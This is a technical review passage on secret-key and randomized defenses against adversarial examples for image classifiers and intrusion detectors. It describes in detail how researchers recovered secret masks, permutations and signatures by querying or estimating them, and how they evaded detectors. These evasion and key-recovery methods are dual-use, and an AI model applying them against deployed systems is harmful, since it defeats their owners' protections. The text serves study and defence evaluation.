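The altered models in the fifth row output the small network's reconstruction of the image instead of the network's hidden activations. The reconstruction looks like the image, so the attacker can treat the whole step as the identity when computing gradients. Adversarial examples from these models did much more damage than those from faithful copies of LINAC with other keys.

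PBA with one substitute did more damage than all 23 transfer models together, even though the transfer models took about a hundred times as much computation as a standard evaluation. LINAC also resisted $L_2$ attacks better than $L_\infty$ attacks throughout, perhaps partly because the $L_2$ budget is smaller. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an $L_2$ length of about 1.7, more than three times the permitted 0.5.

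### Why LINAC's designers claim no robustness

Rusu and colleagues write that LINAC hinders attacks "without making any claims of robustness about our defended classifier". Their results justify the caution. Under the $L_2$ budget, LINAC and shuffling were about equally strong against transfer attacks, with 68% and 69% accuracy, but PBA then broke shuffling completely. LINAC's remaining 61% could fall in the same way if someone found a better substitute for its transformation.

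The substitute could be improved. The team plotted how the classifiers' predictions changed around a few test images and found that the substitute's class boundaries were smoother than the real system's and in different places. They report only one substitute design for LINAC, which has a single layer. They also report the totals for PBA and the transfer attacks separately. An attacker who used both would do at least as well as the better of the two, and probably somewhat better.

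The measured accuracy also depends on the choice of attack. When the team ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on the PBA combination, LINAC kept 68.34% accuracy under the $L_\infty$ budget. A tester who stopped there would have reported almost twice the accuracy that remained under all the attacks.

The team distinguishes between making a classifier insensitive to small perturbations and making harmful perturbations hard to find. LINAC is meant to do only the second. The team's attacks show that harmful perturbations exist for most images, and the team has not proved that an attacker can't find them easily.

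They also assumed that the attacker never sees an answer computed with the right key. They tested the Square attack, which needs only scores, on substitutes and surrogates rather than on the defended classifier, so LINAC's resistance to direct queries is unknown.

### Keeping the weights secret

PBA needs the weights, so a defender might keep them on a server. Extracting the exact weights of a classifier this size through queries is still far from feasible. But a useful server has to answer queries, and it applies the right key to each one. AprilPyone and Kiya had already found that query attacks could succeed on almost every image because of this.

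Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, found the same weakness in a newer type of network. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 pixels, shuffled them in blocks of 16 × 16, and trained a vision transformer on them. Its accuracy on clean images was 97.69%. Three gradient attacks without the key left accuracy at about 94% or higher, but the Square attack reduced it to 0.43%. Averaging the outputs of four models with different keys raised that only to 1.54%. The paper's remedy was to average a random selection of the models for each query, so it relies on fresh randomness as well as keys. Its accuracy against the Square attack was 76.5%.

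A defender who relies on one fixed key therefore has to keep attackers from getting either the model's weights or its answers. This might be possible for a private system with no outside users, but a public server reveals the answers, and a product that customers have in their possession usually exposes both.

### Keyed defenses after PBA

The keyed defenses that MaungMaung and colleagues published in 2023 also used block-wise shuffling, the transformation that PBA had broken. Their two papers cite Rusu and colleagues' work, but neither reports testing its defense against PBA.

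One of them changes what the attacker is allowed to know. In the design that retrains only the first and last layers of a public network, MaungMaung and colleagues keep those layers secret along with the key. PBA in its original form doesn't apply, because the attacker no longer has all the weights to freeze. But the secret is now much larger than a short key, since the two layers contain roughly 880,000 weights, about 4% of the network's total.

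An attacker could still freeze the public middle of the network and train new outer layers. The original public network already has outer layers that work with that middle, so the team's transfer attack from that network is the closest of the reported tests to PBA. The defense withstood it fairly well, but the result doesn't show what would happen if the secret layers leaked while the key stayed hidden. MaungMaung and colleagues say the defense needs more testing against adaptive attacks.

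MaungMaung and colleagues' other design, which they again tested only with transfer attacks, gives each phone or car its own keyed model. An owner who copied the weights from a device could try PBA. Shuffling within a block is still linear, so a small linear layer could in principle replace the shuffling. If the device also stores the key, the owner might read the key instead.

Iijima and colleagues likewise report no PBA test, and they don't cite the paper that introduced it. They write, "Unless secret keys are leaked, adversarial attacks do not break key-based defenses." PBA had broken block-wise shuffling without the key two years earlier. Their defense's high scores against gradient attacks show that it resists attacks that lack a good substitute for the keyed step, as the original shuffling defense also did.

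### Does losing information help?

A defender could also choose a transformation that is harder to imitate. Shuffling preserves every pixel value and is linear, so a linear layer can reproduce it perfectly. LINAC is nonlinear, and it loses detail because ten passes are too few to fit the picture exactly.

Rusu and colleagues tested whether the loss of detail matters. When they fitted the small network for 100 passes and gave the classifier the network's final output, the reconstructions were precise. Clean accuracy rose to 96.91%, but the defense no longer protected against BPDA attacks. A nearly perfect copy of the picture is much the same under any key, so the attacker can ignore the key.

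They also varied the number of passes while keeping the middle-layer activations, and attacked each version with examples from the network adversarially trained for $L_2$:

| Fitting passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $L_\infty$ | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.74% | 49.01% | 70.65% |
| 10 | 93.08% | 44.06% | 74.19% |
| 50 | 95.87% | 35.90% | 78.06% |

Discarding more detail made the defense stronger against $L_\infty$ attacks but weaker against $L_2$ attacks, partly because the classifier made more mistakes on clean images. These were transfer attacks, so the table doesn't show whether a lossier version would also resist PBA better. The failure of JPEG compression had already shown that discarding detail is not enough without a key.

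### Attacks on similar classifiers

No attack on LINAC itself seems to have appeared since 2022, although Rusu and colleagues made one easy to test by releasing the code and trained weights and printing the key in the paper. They drew the key from a random number generator seeded with 42, a very common choice. That is harmless in an experiment, but in a real system an attacker who tried popular seeds first could find the 64-bit key in a few guesses.

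Two later groups attacked other classifiers that fit a small network to each image. Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, studied a keyless version that classifies images from the fitted parameters. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 32/256, gradient descent through all the fitting steps reduced accuracy only from 98% to 80%. BPDA, which ran the fitting forwards but treated it as the identity when computing gradients, reduced accuracy to about 8%. The fitting had weakened the gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Oddly, BPDA did almost as much damage with a budget of 4/256, although a much smaller budget normally leaves far more images correctly classified.

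An attacker can't use BPDA directly against LINAC without the seed, because BPDA has to run the fitting in the forward pass. But the result suggests that LINAC might offer little protection if the seed leaks.

In 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues came closer to LINAC's setting in *Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers*. Their attacker knows the classifier's weights but not the starting point for the fitting, and trains a fast substitute that predicts the fitted network's weights from the image. They tested five classifiers, and on CIFAR-10 the attacks reduced accuracy to 0.5% or less. They conclude that such classifiers are not robust in this realistic setting.

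But those figures are for the classifier with the substitute in front of it. When Kim and colleagues put the altered images through the real fitting, the five classifiers were still 32.7% to 50.5% accurate, between 2 and 13 percentage points below their accuracy on clean images. The attacks transferred much better on handwritten digits, where they lowered accuracy by 24 to 67 points. Rusu and colleagues saw a similar gap with LINAC, where PBA reduced accuracy to 0% on the substitute system but only to 35% on the real one.

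## Can a secret inside the model or detector serve as a key?

A scrambling key changes the input before it reaches the classifier. Other defenders have hidden the secret further inside, for example in the rule a detector uses to judge inputs or in a weakness planted in the neural network during training. Engineers who protect computer networks tried this first, and other researchers soon found ways to recover their keys.

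### Keyed intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when a packet looks different. Anagram, which Ke Wang, Janak Parekh and Salvatore Stolfo presented in 2006, records the short runs of bytes that occur in normal packets. It scores a new packet by the share of its runs that are missing from this record. An attacker can lower that share by padding malicious code with ordinary content, which is called a mimicry attack. To counter this, Anagram uses a secret random mask to divide each packet's bytes into groups, which it scores separately. An attacker who doesn't know the mask can't tell which padding will be grouped with which piece of the malicious code.

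Pastrana, Orfila and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Anagram revisited*, showed that an attacker can recover the detector's secret mask by sending the system chosen inputs for a short time. They also found that an attacker who knows the mask can evade the detector more easily than if it had no mask.

*KIDS* (Mrdovic and Drazenovic, 2010) follows the example of ciphers more closely. Its method is public, and its key is a secret set of delimiters, the byte values at which the detector cuts traffic into words. If the delimiters are "=" and "&", the packet text "user=admin&id=7" is cut into "user", "admin", "id" and "7". If they are "e" and "i", the same text becomes "us", "r=adm", "n&" and "d=7". The detector learns which words are normal under its own delimiters, so an attacker who doesn't know them can't easily tell which padding will look normal.

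Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, found that an attacker who can probe the detector and see its responses can recover the key with only a small number of queries.

This weakness exists despite the large number of possible keys. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 2²⁵⁶ sets of delimiters, as many as there are keys for the strongest version of the standard cipher AES. But if an attacker can use one probe to test whether a given value is a delimiter, about 256 probes will reveal the whole key. AES doesn't allow this, because a guess with 255 of the 256 key bits right looks no better than a random guess.

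### Secret codes for the classes

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*, put the key at the output of a neural network. An ordinary digit classifier has ten outputs, one for each digit. Theirs has $t$ outputs, and the key gives each digit a random code of $t$ zeros and ones. Training minimizes the squared difference between the outputs and the code of the correct class:

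$$L = \frac{1}{nt}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\big(f_j(x_i) - c_j(y_i)\big)^2,$$

where $f_j(x_i)$ is the $j$-th output for image $x_i$, and $c_j(y_i)$ is the $j$-th digit of the code for its label.

Suppose the code for a 3 is 1011010 and the code for an 8 is 0110011. A clean 3 should give outputs close to the first code. If an altered 3 gives 1111010 and no class has that code, the system rejects the image. There are 128 seven-bit codes and only ten classes, so most codes match no class.

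Each position in the code splits the ten classes into two groups, and there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 ways to do that. A code with 20 positions therefore has about 2¹⁸⁰ possible tables. Zhao and colleagues concluded that an attacker couldn't feasibly find the right one.

On handwritten digits, the keyed network's clean accuracy was 98.62%, compared with 99.25% for the original. It rejected or correctly classified between 94% and 99% of the adversarial examples. But these examples were computed on the original network, which had no key, and then transferred to the keyed one. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, this rate fell from 95.66% to 94.14% as Zhao and colleagues raised the attack's confidence setting, which pushes each example further past the original network's decision boundary. Like Taran and colleagues' first results with shuffled pixels, these figures may partly reflect perturbations that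 were too small to transfer.

An attacker may not need to know the codes. To pass the check, an altered 3 has to produce the code of some other digit. If the last hidden layer responds to the altered 3 as it does to a real 8, the network will output the code for an 8, whatever that code is. Zhao and colleagues allow the attacker to know all the weights except those of the final keyed layer, so the key doesn't hide the hidden layer's responses. The attacker could record the responses to real 8s and use gradient descent to alter the 3 until its response is close to them.

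### Forbidden activations

Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019) hid the secret in a network's activations, the numbers its neurons pass on. In *The Taboo Trap*, they trained a network never to produce certain activations on normal inputs, and treated any input that produced one as an attack. They first circulated the idea in 2018.

In the basic version, the defender runs the training images through the network, records the largest activation in each layer for each image, and uses these records to set a threshold for each layer. The defender then retrains the network with a penalty for each activation above its layer's threshold, until ordinary images almost never produce one. Once the network is in use, the detector flags any input that produces even one activation above its layer's threshold. The check adds almost no computation, which matters on the cheap devices that Shumailov and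 colleagues had in mind.

They cite Kerckhoffs and propose using the choice of taboo as the key. A defender can restrict different layers or activation ranges. One version allowed only activations between 0 and 1, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. They tested three taboos on a small digit classifier, keeping false alarms below 1%. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each taboo detected.

| Attack | Upper limit in every layer | Range of 0–1 in the first layer | Three separate ranges in every layer |
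|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| Projected gradient descent | 94% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepFool | 1% | 12% | 6% |

DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which probably leaves most activations in their usual ranges. None of these attacks was designed to avoid the taboos. Shumailov and colleagues accept that attacks that refine an example over many steps can break their defense, and they recommend it only against large-scale attacks that use little computation. Detecting over 90% of single-step attacks with almost no added computation is useful for that purpose.

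The taboo has several faults as a key. The middle row of the table shows that protection depends heavily on which taboo the defender chooses, whereas a well-designed cipher is about equally strong under every key. Shumailov and colleagues do not describe a procedure for drawing a taboo at random, and changing it means retraining the network.

An attacker who has the weights can probably also discover the taboo by running ordinary images through the network and seeing which activations never occur. With the three separate ranges, almost no activations would fall between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4. The attacker could then penalize those values in the attack, as the defender did in training.

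### Trapdoors that catch attackers

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, deliberately made the network easier to fool, but only in ways the defender could recognize. They planted a weakness, called a trapdoor, for each label they wanted to protect. An attacker trying to make the network label a cat as a dog should find the trapdoor first, because it is an easier route than any natural weakness.

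In the version that protects every label, each trapdoor is a pattern of five small squares of random noise, blended faintly into the image. Inside the squares, the altered pixel is 90% of the original value and 10% of the noise, so a brightness of 200 with a noise value of 100 becomes 190. Training teaches the network to classify ordinary images correctly and to give the protected label $y_t$ to any image containing the trapdoor $\Delta$:

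$$\min_\theta\ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, L(f_\theta(x + \Delta), y_t),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the trapdoor gets. The defender then records the network's average activations on images with the trapdoor, taken just before the final scores become probabilities. This average is the trapdoor's signature:

$$S_\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x + \Delta)\big].$$

The detector compares each new image's activations with the signature for the predicted label and flags the image if the two point in nearly the same direction.

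Shan and colleagues assume that attackers have the trained weights but not the training data or the detector. They say the defender can reset both the trapdoor and the detector if the secret leaks. But the trapdoor is part of the weights, so resetting it means retraining the network.

Shan and colleagues tried six standard attacks on four image collections. With a trapdoor for every label and a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples in every case. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most. Computing the examples on a surrogate model did not help the attacker. A surrogate trained on the protected network's answers learned the trapdoors too, and the detector caught more than 95% of the examples computed on it. Examples computed on the original network, which had no trapdoors, fooled the protected one at most 3% of the time.

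They also proved that the model will very probably assign the protected label to an image whose activations closely resemble the trapdoor's. This explains why an attack through the trapdoor works, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show an attacker has to use the trapdoor.

### How the trapdoors gave away their signature

In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reports that he took two and a half hours to get past the trapdoors, from first looking at the code to the final attack. He began by giving the attacker the signature. He measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image. An ordinary gradient attack on the classifier and the detector together lowered the AUC to 0.46, where random guessing would give 0.5.

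That attack wasted some of its effort, because it could go on fooling the classifier more and more convincingly while the detector still caught it. Carlini therefore worked on one target at a time. If the classifier still gave the right label, the attack took a step toward a wrong one, and if the label was already wrong, it took a step away from the signature. The two kinds of step often undid each other, so he removed from the first any part that would make the image more suspicious. If $g_x$ is the gradient for fooling the classifier and $g_d$ the gradient of the detector's suspicion, the attack moves along

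$$g_x - \frac{g_x \cdot g_d}{\lVert g_d \rVert^2}\, g_d .$$

For example, if $g_x = (3, 1)$ and $g_d = (0, 1)$, the attack moves along (3, 0), which still helps to fool the classifier but leaves the suspicion score unchanged for small steps. The attack lowered the detector's AUC to 0.02, meaning that the detector almost always scored the clean image as more suspicious than the adversarial one.

He then took the signature away from the attacker, who could easily estimate it. The defense relies on ordinary adversarial examples having activations close to the signature. The attacker can therefore run an ordinary attack $A$ on many images and average the resulting activations:

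$$\tilde{S} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(A(x))\big].$$

The attacker uses $\tilde{S}$ in place of the real signature and proceeds as before. The attacker does all of this on their own copy of the network, without querying the detector. The defender can't fix the leak by choosing a better trapdoor, because the more reliably a trapdoor attracts attacks, the more accurately those attacks reveal its signature.

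Shan and colleagues included both attacks in the final version of their paper and agreed that they broke the basic defense. On handwritten digits, the attack with the known signature succeeded almost 90% of the time. Shan and colleagues then had the detector compare only a random 5% of the neurons, a selection it could change at any moment. This cut the success rate to about 40%. Adding more trapdoors helped only a little. Carlini called his break partial because he did not test the amended defense.

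A year later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked the version with random neurons with a refined form of the same method. Shan and colleagues had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when they could change each pixel by at most 1% of its range. Under the same limit and with 5% false alarms, the new attack succeeded every time, even though it had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. Even when the detector rejected half of all clean images, the attack succeeded at least 92% of the time. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the examples evaded their detector.

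Bryniarski and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the detector, so they did not measure how much protection a secret signature adds. Carlini's estimate suggests that it adds little against anyone who has the weights.

### A detector with secret bits

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, a team at Fujitsu proposed a detector that uses one secret bit per pixel value to round that value to a nearby prime number. A brightness of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes the whole number 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. The detector stores 0.37 if the secret bit is 0 and 0.41 if it is 1. A small color image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so it needs 3,072 bits.

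The detector finds which known images are closest to the input image according to a neural network's internal features, and which are closest after the prime rounding. The team expects an adversarial perturbation to disturb the first set of neighbors much more than the second. The detector summarizes the mismatch in six numbers, and a small classifier uses them to decide whether the image is clean.

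The team's simulated attacker, who has to guess both the bits and how the defender generated them, treats the unknown string $b$ as random, with the probability

$$p(b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}}\ \prod_{j=1}^{D} p_m^{\,b_j}\,(1 - p_m)^{1 - b_j}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of bits, and each $m$ in the set $\mathcal{M}$ is one guess about how the defender made them. To draw a string, the attacker picks one of these guesses at random and then sets each bit to 1 with probability $p_m$, which might be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The attack looks for an altered image $x$ that maximizes

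$$L(f(x), y) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{b \sim p(b)}\big[C(x, x_0; b)\big],$$

where $C$ measures how far the features of $x$, with and without the prime rounding, have moved from those of the original image $x_0$. The attacker estimates the average from a sample of random strings. This is easier than averaging over scrambling keys, because the classifier's weights don't depend on the bits and the attacker needs no new surrogate for each guess.

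The detector still caught 84–90% of these attacks, compared with about 98% of ordinary gradient attacks on CIFAR-10. The team tried two versions of the attack, which differ only in that the second gives double weight to the network's own features. Neither version tries to learn the bits by querying the detector. Hiding how the defender generated the bits adds no security, since a published method of 3,072 fair coin tosses would already leave far too many strings to guess.

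The secret bits may also have too little effect to matter. In the paper's CIFAR-10 example, the rounding works with whole numbers up to 10,000, so the two primes on either side of a brightness value are at most 0.0036 apart. That is less than one step (0.0039) on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Even if an attacker guessed every bit wrong, each value in the rounded image would be off by less than one level, while a typical perturbation budget is eight levels. If the detector is hard to fool, the reason is probably the comparison between the two sets of neighbors and not the secret. Running the same attacks with the true bits would show whether the secret makes a difference.

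### How AI-Guardian works

AI-Guardian, which Hong Zhu, Shengzhi Zhang and Kai Chen presented at a leading security conference in 2023, also planted a secret pattern in a network. Unlike Shan and colleagues, they used the pattern on every image, including honest ones. The defense has three secrets:

- a mask $M$, which has a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to overwrite;
- a pattern $Z$, which supplies the new values for the overwritten pixels;
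- a permutation $P$, which reorders the class labels.

The server combines the image with the pattern by computing

$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1 - M) \cdot Z,$$

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Take an image of four pixels, (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7), with the mask (1, 0, 1, 1) and a pattern whose second value is 0.5. The server keeps the first, third and fourth pixels and replaces the second, so the result is (0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7).

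The designers trained a single network $f$ to do two jobs. On an ordinary image it gives the correct label, so $f(x) = y$. On an image with the pattern it gives the permuted label, so $f(t(x)) = P(y)$. The defended classifier adds the pattern, runs the network and reverses the permutation:

$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big).$$

If $P$ turns 3 into 7, the network labels a plain 3 as "3" and a 3 with the pattern as "7". The server then translates the "7" back into "3". The designers also trained the network on adversarial examples.

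The network $f$ can be public. An attacker can compute an adversarial example on it, but the example is supposed to fail once the server adds the pattern. The designers argued that the pattern was safe because it "is only stored and applied at the server side", so an attacker would have to hack the server to get it.

This argument doesn't apply here, because the server uses all three secrets to compute every answer, and the designers assume that an attacker can query the server and see the score for each class. Carlini recovered the secrets one after another, using attack code that GPT-4 wrote under his direction.

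### Recovering the mask, the permutation and the pattern

The server's mask overwrites certain pixels, so changing their original values can't affect the scores. In the four-pixel example, the mask sets the second pixel to 0.5, so (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7) both become (0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7) and get identical scores. If an attacker changes the first pixel instead, the network receives a different image and the scores change.

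Carlini's attack first sends an all-black image. It then sends one image for each pixel, with that pixel white and the rest black, and compares the scores with those for the all-black image. If the scores match, the server overwrites that pixel. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so the attack takes 785 queries. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible masks, about 10²³⁶, but the attacker doesn't have to try them all because, as with the delimiters in KIDS, each part of the secret can be tested separately.

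Recovering the permutation took no queries, because it can be worked out from the public network. Training had taught that network to change its answer from $y$ to $P(y)$ whenever the pattern appeared, so inputs of class $y$ are easiest to push into class $P(y)$. If $P$ turns 3 into 7, it should be easier to find one perturbation that makes many different 3s look like 7s than one that makes them look like 5s.

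For each pair of digits, Carlini searched for such a perturbation with only ten steps of gradient descent, which make much progress only where the network is unusually easy to fool. He then took the easiest target for each digit as its permuted label. The trapdoors of Shan and colleagues had relied on the same effect. A weakness trained into a network is easier to find than a natural one, so it attracts attacks, but finding it also reveals what the defender planted.

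With $M$ and $P$ known, only the pattern remained. The attacker can build a copy of the defended classifier with a guessed pattern $Z'$ and adjust the guess until the copy's scores match the server's:

$$\min_{Z'}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big\lVert g(x) - P^{-1}\big(f(M \cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z')\big) \big\rVert\Big],$$

where $f$ and $g$ return the scores for all the classes. The first term consists of answers that the server has already given. The second uses only the public network, so the attacker can compute its gradient with respect to $Z'$ and improve the guess by gradient descent. Each answer contains ten scores, and the pattern has at most 784 unknown values, so about 78 answers are enough. Any images will do, and the attacker can reuse the answers from the search for the mask.

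| Secret | Possible values | What the attacker used | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 2⁷⁸⁴ | Scores from the server | 785 |
| Permutation | 10!, about 3.6 million | The public network | 0 |
| Pattern | 256 for each overwritten pixel | The public network and the earlier scores | 0 |

Each step recovered its secret perfectly on all 100 of Carlini's test models.

After that, the attacker knows the whole defended classifier and can run ordinary projected gradient descent on it. Carlini did this on the models that AI-Guardian's designers had released, allowing brightness changes of up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is large but standard for handwritten digits, and the designers had used it themselves. He chose a random wrong label for each image and made the classifier give that label 92% of the time. In the other 8% it gave a different wrong label, so its accuracy was 0%.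 The designers had claimed a robustness of 98%. They acknowledged that the attack fooled their defense.

The attacker needs the 785 queries only once, to recover the secrets, and can then create further adversarial examples without any queries. If the defender changed the secrets, the network would need retraining, and the attacker could then repeat the same short procedure.

Returning only labels would make the pattern harder to recover, because most single-pixel changes leave the label the same whether or not the server overwrites the pixel. An attacker could start from an image close to a class boundary, as Sitawarin and colleagues did when they identified hidden preprocessing from labels alone, but this would take more queries than an attack that uses scores. The attacker would still get the permutation from the public network.

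### The warning signs

Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because its evaluation convinced him he could break it. The designers reported that attackers who could replace the central 90% of an image still succeeded less than 15% of the time. For that to be true, the classifier would have to recognize digits almost entirely from the border of the image.

Another of the designers' results was impossible. They let attackers change every pixel by up to 2.0, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reported a success rate below 30%. A change of 1.0 is already enough to turn any image into any other, such as a 3 into a real picture of an 8. An attack that fails with that much freedom isn't working, so its failures at smaller limits aren't evidence that the defense works.

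The success rates also sometimes fell as the budget grew. One attack on handwritten digits succeeded 20% of the time with a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% with a budget of 1.0. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a sound attack should succeed at least as often.

The designers' most serious omission was that they never tried to extract their own secrets through queries and gave no reason to think it would be difficult. Carlini found this surprising. Testing whether the mask could be extracted would have taken 785 queries to their own model.

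## Does fresh randomness at each prediction help?

Carlini could recover AI-Guardian's mask pixel by pixel because the server applied the same mask to all 785 queries. If it had drawn a new mask for each image, there would have been no single mask for him to recover. Some defenders therefore randomize every prediction, for example by resizing the image by a random amount, adding random noise, or picking one of several classifiers at random.

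Fresh draws pass both of the 2019 guide's tests for a secret, even when the defender publishes their distribution, so such a defense satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. But the attacker wants a wrong label, not the draw. For an altered image $x'$ with correct label $y$, what matters is

$$p(x') = \Pr_{r \sim R}\big[f_r(x') = y\big],$$

the probability that the classifier gets it right under a fresh draw. This number depends only on the weights and the public distribution $R$, so an attacker who has the weights can estimate it at home. If a perturbation fools the classifier under 900 of 1,000 equally likely draws, it works nine times out of ten. Hiding the draw helps only to the extent that different draws call for different perturbations.

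### Random resizing and the Barrage of Random Transforms

In 2018, Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed randomly resizing and padding each image before classification. The method had come second in a 2017 competition on adversarial robustness. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) point out in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that its designers had not tested it against an attacker who knew the transformations. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) report in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that later work overcame the defense by applying the same random transformations while computing the attack. Xie was among the researchers who did this.

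*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines many individually weak transformations, such as blurring, added noise, color changes and compression, and applies a random selection in random order. There are about 12 trillion ways to choose and order 10 transformations out of 25, even before their strengths vary. NVIDIA, whose processors the team used for its experiments, reported that the classifier's top five guesses included the correct label for 57.1% of images under attack, 24 times the figure for earlier defenses.

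Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner could not get the original code or weights, so they built their own version and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. Some of the transformations have no useful gradient, so the original evaluation had used BPDA, which trained a small network to imitate each transformation. The new tests kept the random draws and the number of attack steps the same and changed only how the attacker computed the gradients.

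| Gradients used by the attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% |
| Trained imitations of most transformations | 52.32% |
| Every transformation treated as the identity | 36.49% |
| Exact gradients where available, imitations elsewhere | 25.24% |

Attacking through the trained imitations worked less well than ignoring the transformations altogether. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitating network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, whereas cropping a 224 × 224 image can move pixels much further. The networks had also learned from unaltered images, but during an attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. So about half of the accuracy the defense kept under the original style of attack came from bad gradients, which the attacker could fix without predicting any random draw.

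Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to strengthen the defense by using only transformations with usable gradients and tuning their strengths and probabilities for robustness. On Imagenette, this version kept 70.79% accuracy under a standard attack with Expectation over Transformation (EOT) and 85.46% under AutoAttack. Their own attack, which used a different loss and a better optimizer to cope with noisy gradients, cut accuracy to 6.34%. On CIFAR-10 the gap was much smaller, with 33.83% accuracy under the standard attack and 29.91% under theirs. Training the randomized classifier on adversarial examples made it more robust on CIFAR-10, but still less robust than ordinary adversarial training without random transformations.

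### Trying the same input again

Randomness can also help the attacker. A randomized classifier may give the same image different labels on different tries, so an attack that fails once may succeed when resubmitted. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

If the classifier labels an altered image correctly with probability $p$ and draws afresh each time, it labels the image correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. For $p = 0.95$,

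$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36, \qquad 0.95^{100} \approx 0.006.$$

An attack that fails 95% of the time therefore has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, and a more than 99% chance in 100 tries. The attacker needs only the labels and can submit the same image each time.

If the defender instead draws the random values once and reuses them, by fixing the seed of the random-number generator, each image is either always classified correctly or always misclassified. Let $p$ be the probability that a random draw classifies a given image correctly, and $N$ the number of times the attacker submits it. Averaged over inputs and seeds, the fixed version keeps an accuracy of $\mathbb{E}[p]$ however often the attacker resubmits, while the random version's accuracy across all $N$ tries falls to $\mathbb{E}[p^N]$, which is never higher. With 100 altered images that each have $p = 0.95$, the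 fixed version would get about 95 right indefinitely. The random version would on average get 36 right through 20 tries and fewer than one through 100. For a single image, though, the fixed version may be worse, because an unlucky seed makes the attack work every time.

This argument covers an attacker who repeatedly sends the same input. If the seed is fixed, the attacker can instead send slightly different versions of the image, some of which may succeed. A fixed seed is also a lasting secret, so it is open to the extraction attacks that fresh draws prevent.

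Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. At every size, including the 100 copies the defense's designers had used, the random version became less robust than the fixed one as the attacker made more attempts.

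Voting slows the attacker down when $p$ is well above one half. At $p = 0.95$, a majority of five independent draws is wrong only about 0.12% of the time, so an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. But a larger vote makes the classifier less random. With enough draws, it is in effect a fixed public function with no secret to protect it.

### What happens when the draws stop changing

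If a randomized defense stops attacks by being unpredictable, fixing its noise should make it much weaker. Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by running projected gradient descent against three defenses, both with fresh noise at each prediction and with the noise fixed.

For randomized smoothing, the two versions had the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five copies. The second defense adds noise to an image and then adjusts the image step by step until a trained model scores it as more typical of the training data. Its robustness was nearly identical with and without fresh noise at all four perturbation limits the team compared.

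The third defense, diffusion purification, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by gradually cleaning up noise. The aim is to wash out the attacker's perturbation along with the added noise. Here randomness seemed to matter more:

| Noise used | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One pattern every time | 67% |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83% |
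| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

The defense did as well when it rotated among three patterns as it did with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of its robustness comes from the cleaning step, since 67% is about three-quarters of 88%. The other 21 percentage points probably reflect a weakness in the attack. An attacker can average over three patterns, so the attacker's uncertainty can't contribute much to a defense that needs only three. Researchers have since designed stronger attacks on diffusion purification, so the 88% figure doesn't measure how robust it is today.

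*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect fixed draws to work. It proves that a randomized classifier can be replaced by one that draws several sets of random values in advance and takes a majority vote, with roughly the same performance. The vote must be reliable for every altered image the attacker might find, so it may need more draws than it would for a single image. Fixing the noise has a drawback for randomized smoothing, because its mathematical guarantee assumes fresh noise. An attacker who knows the fixed noise could in principle tailor the attack to it, but in the experiments this knowledge gave almost no advantage.

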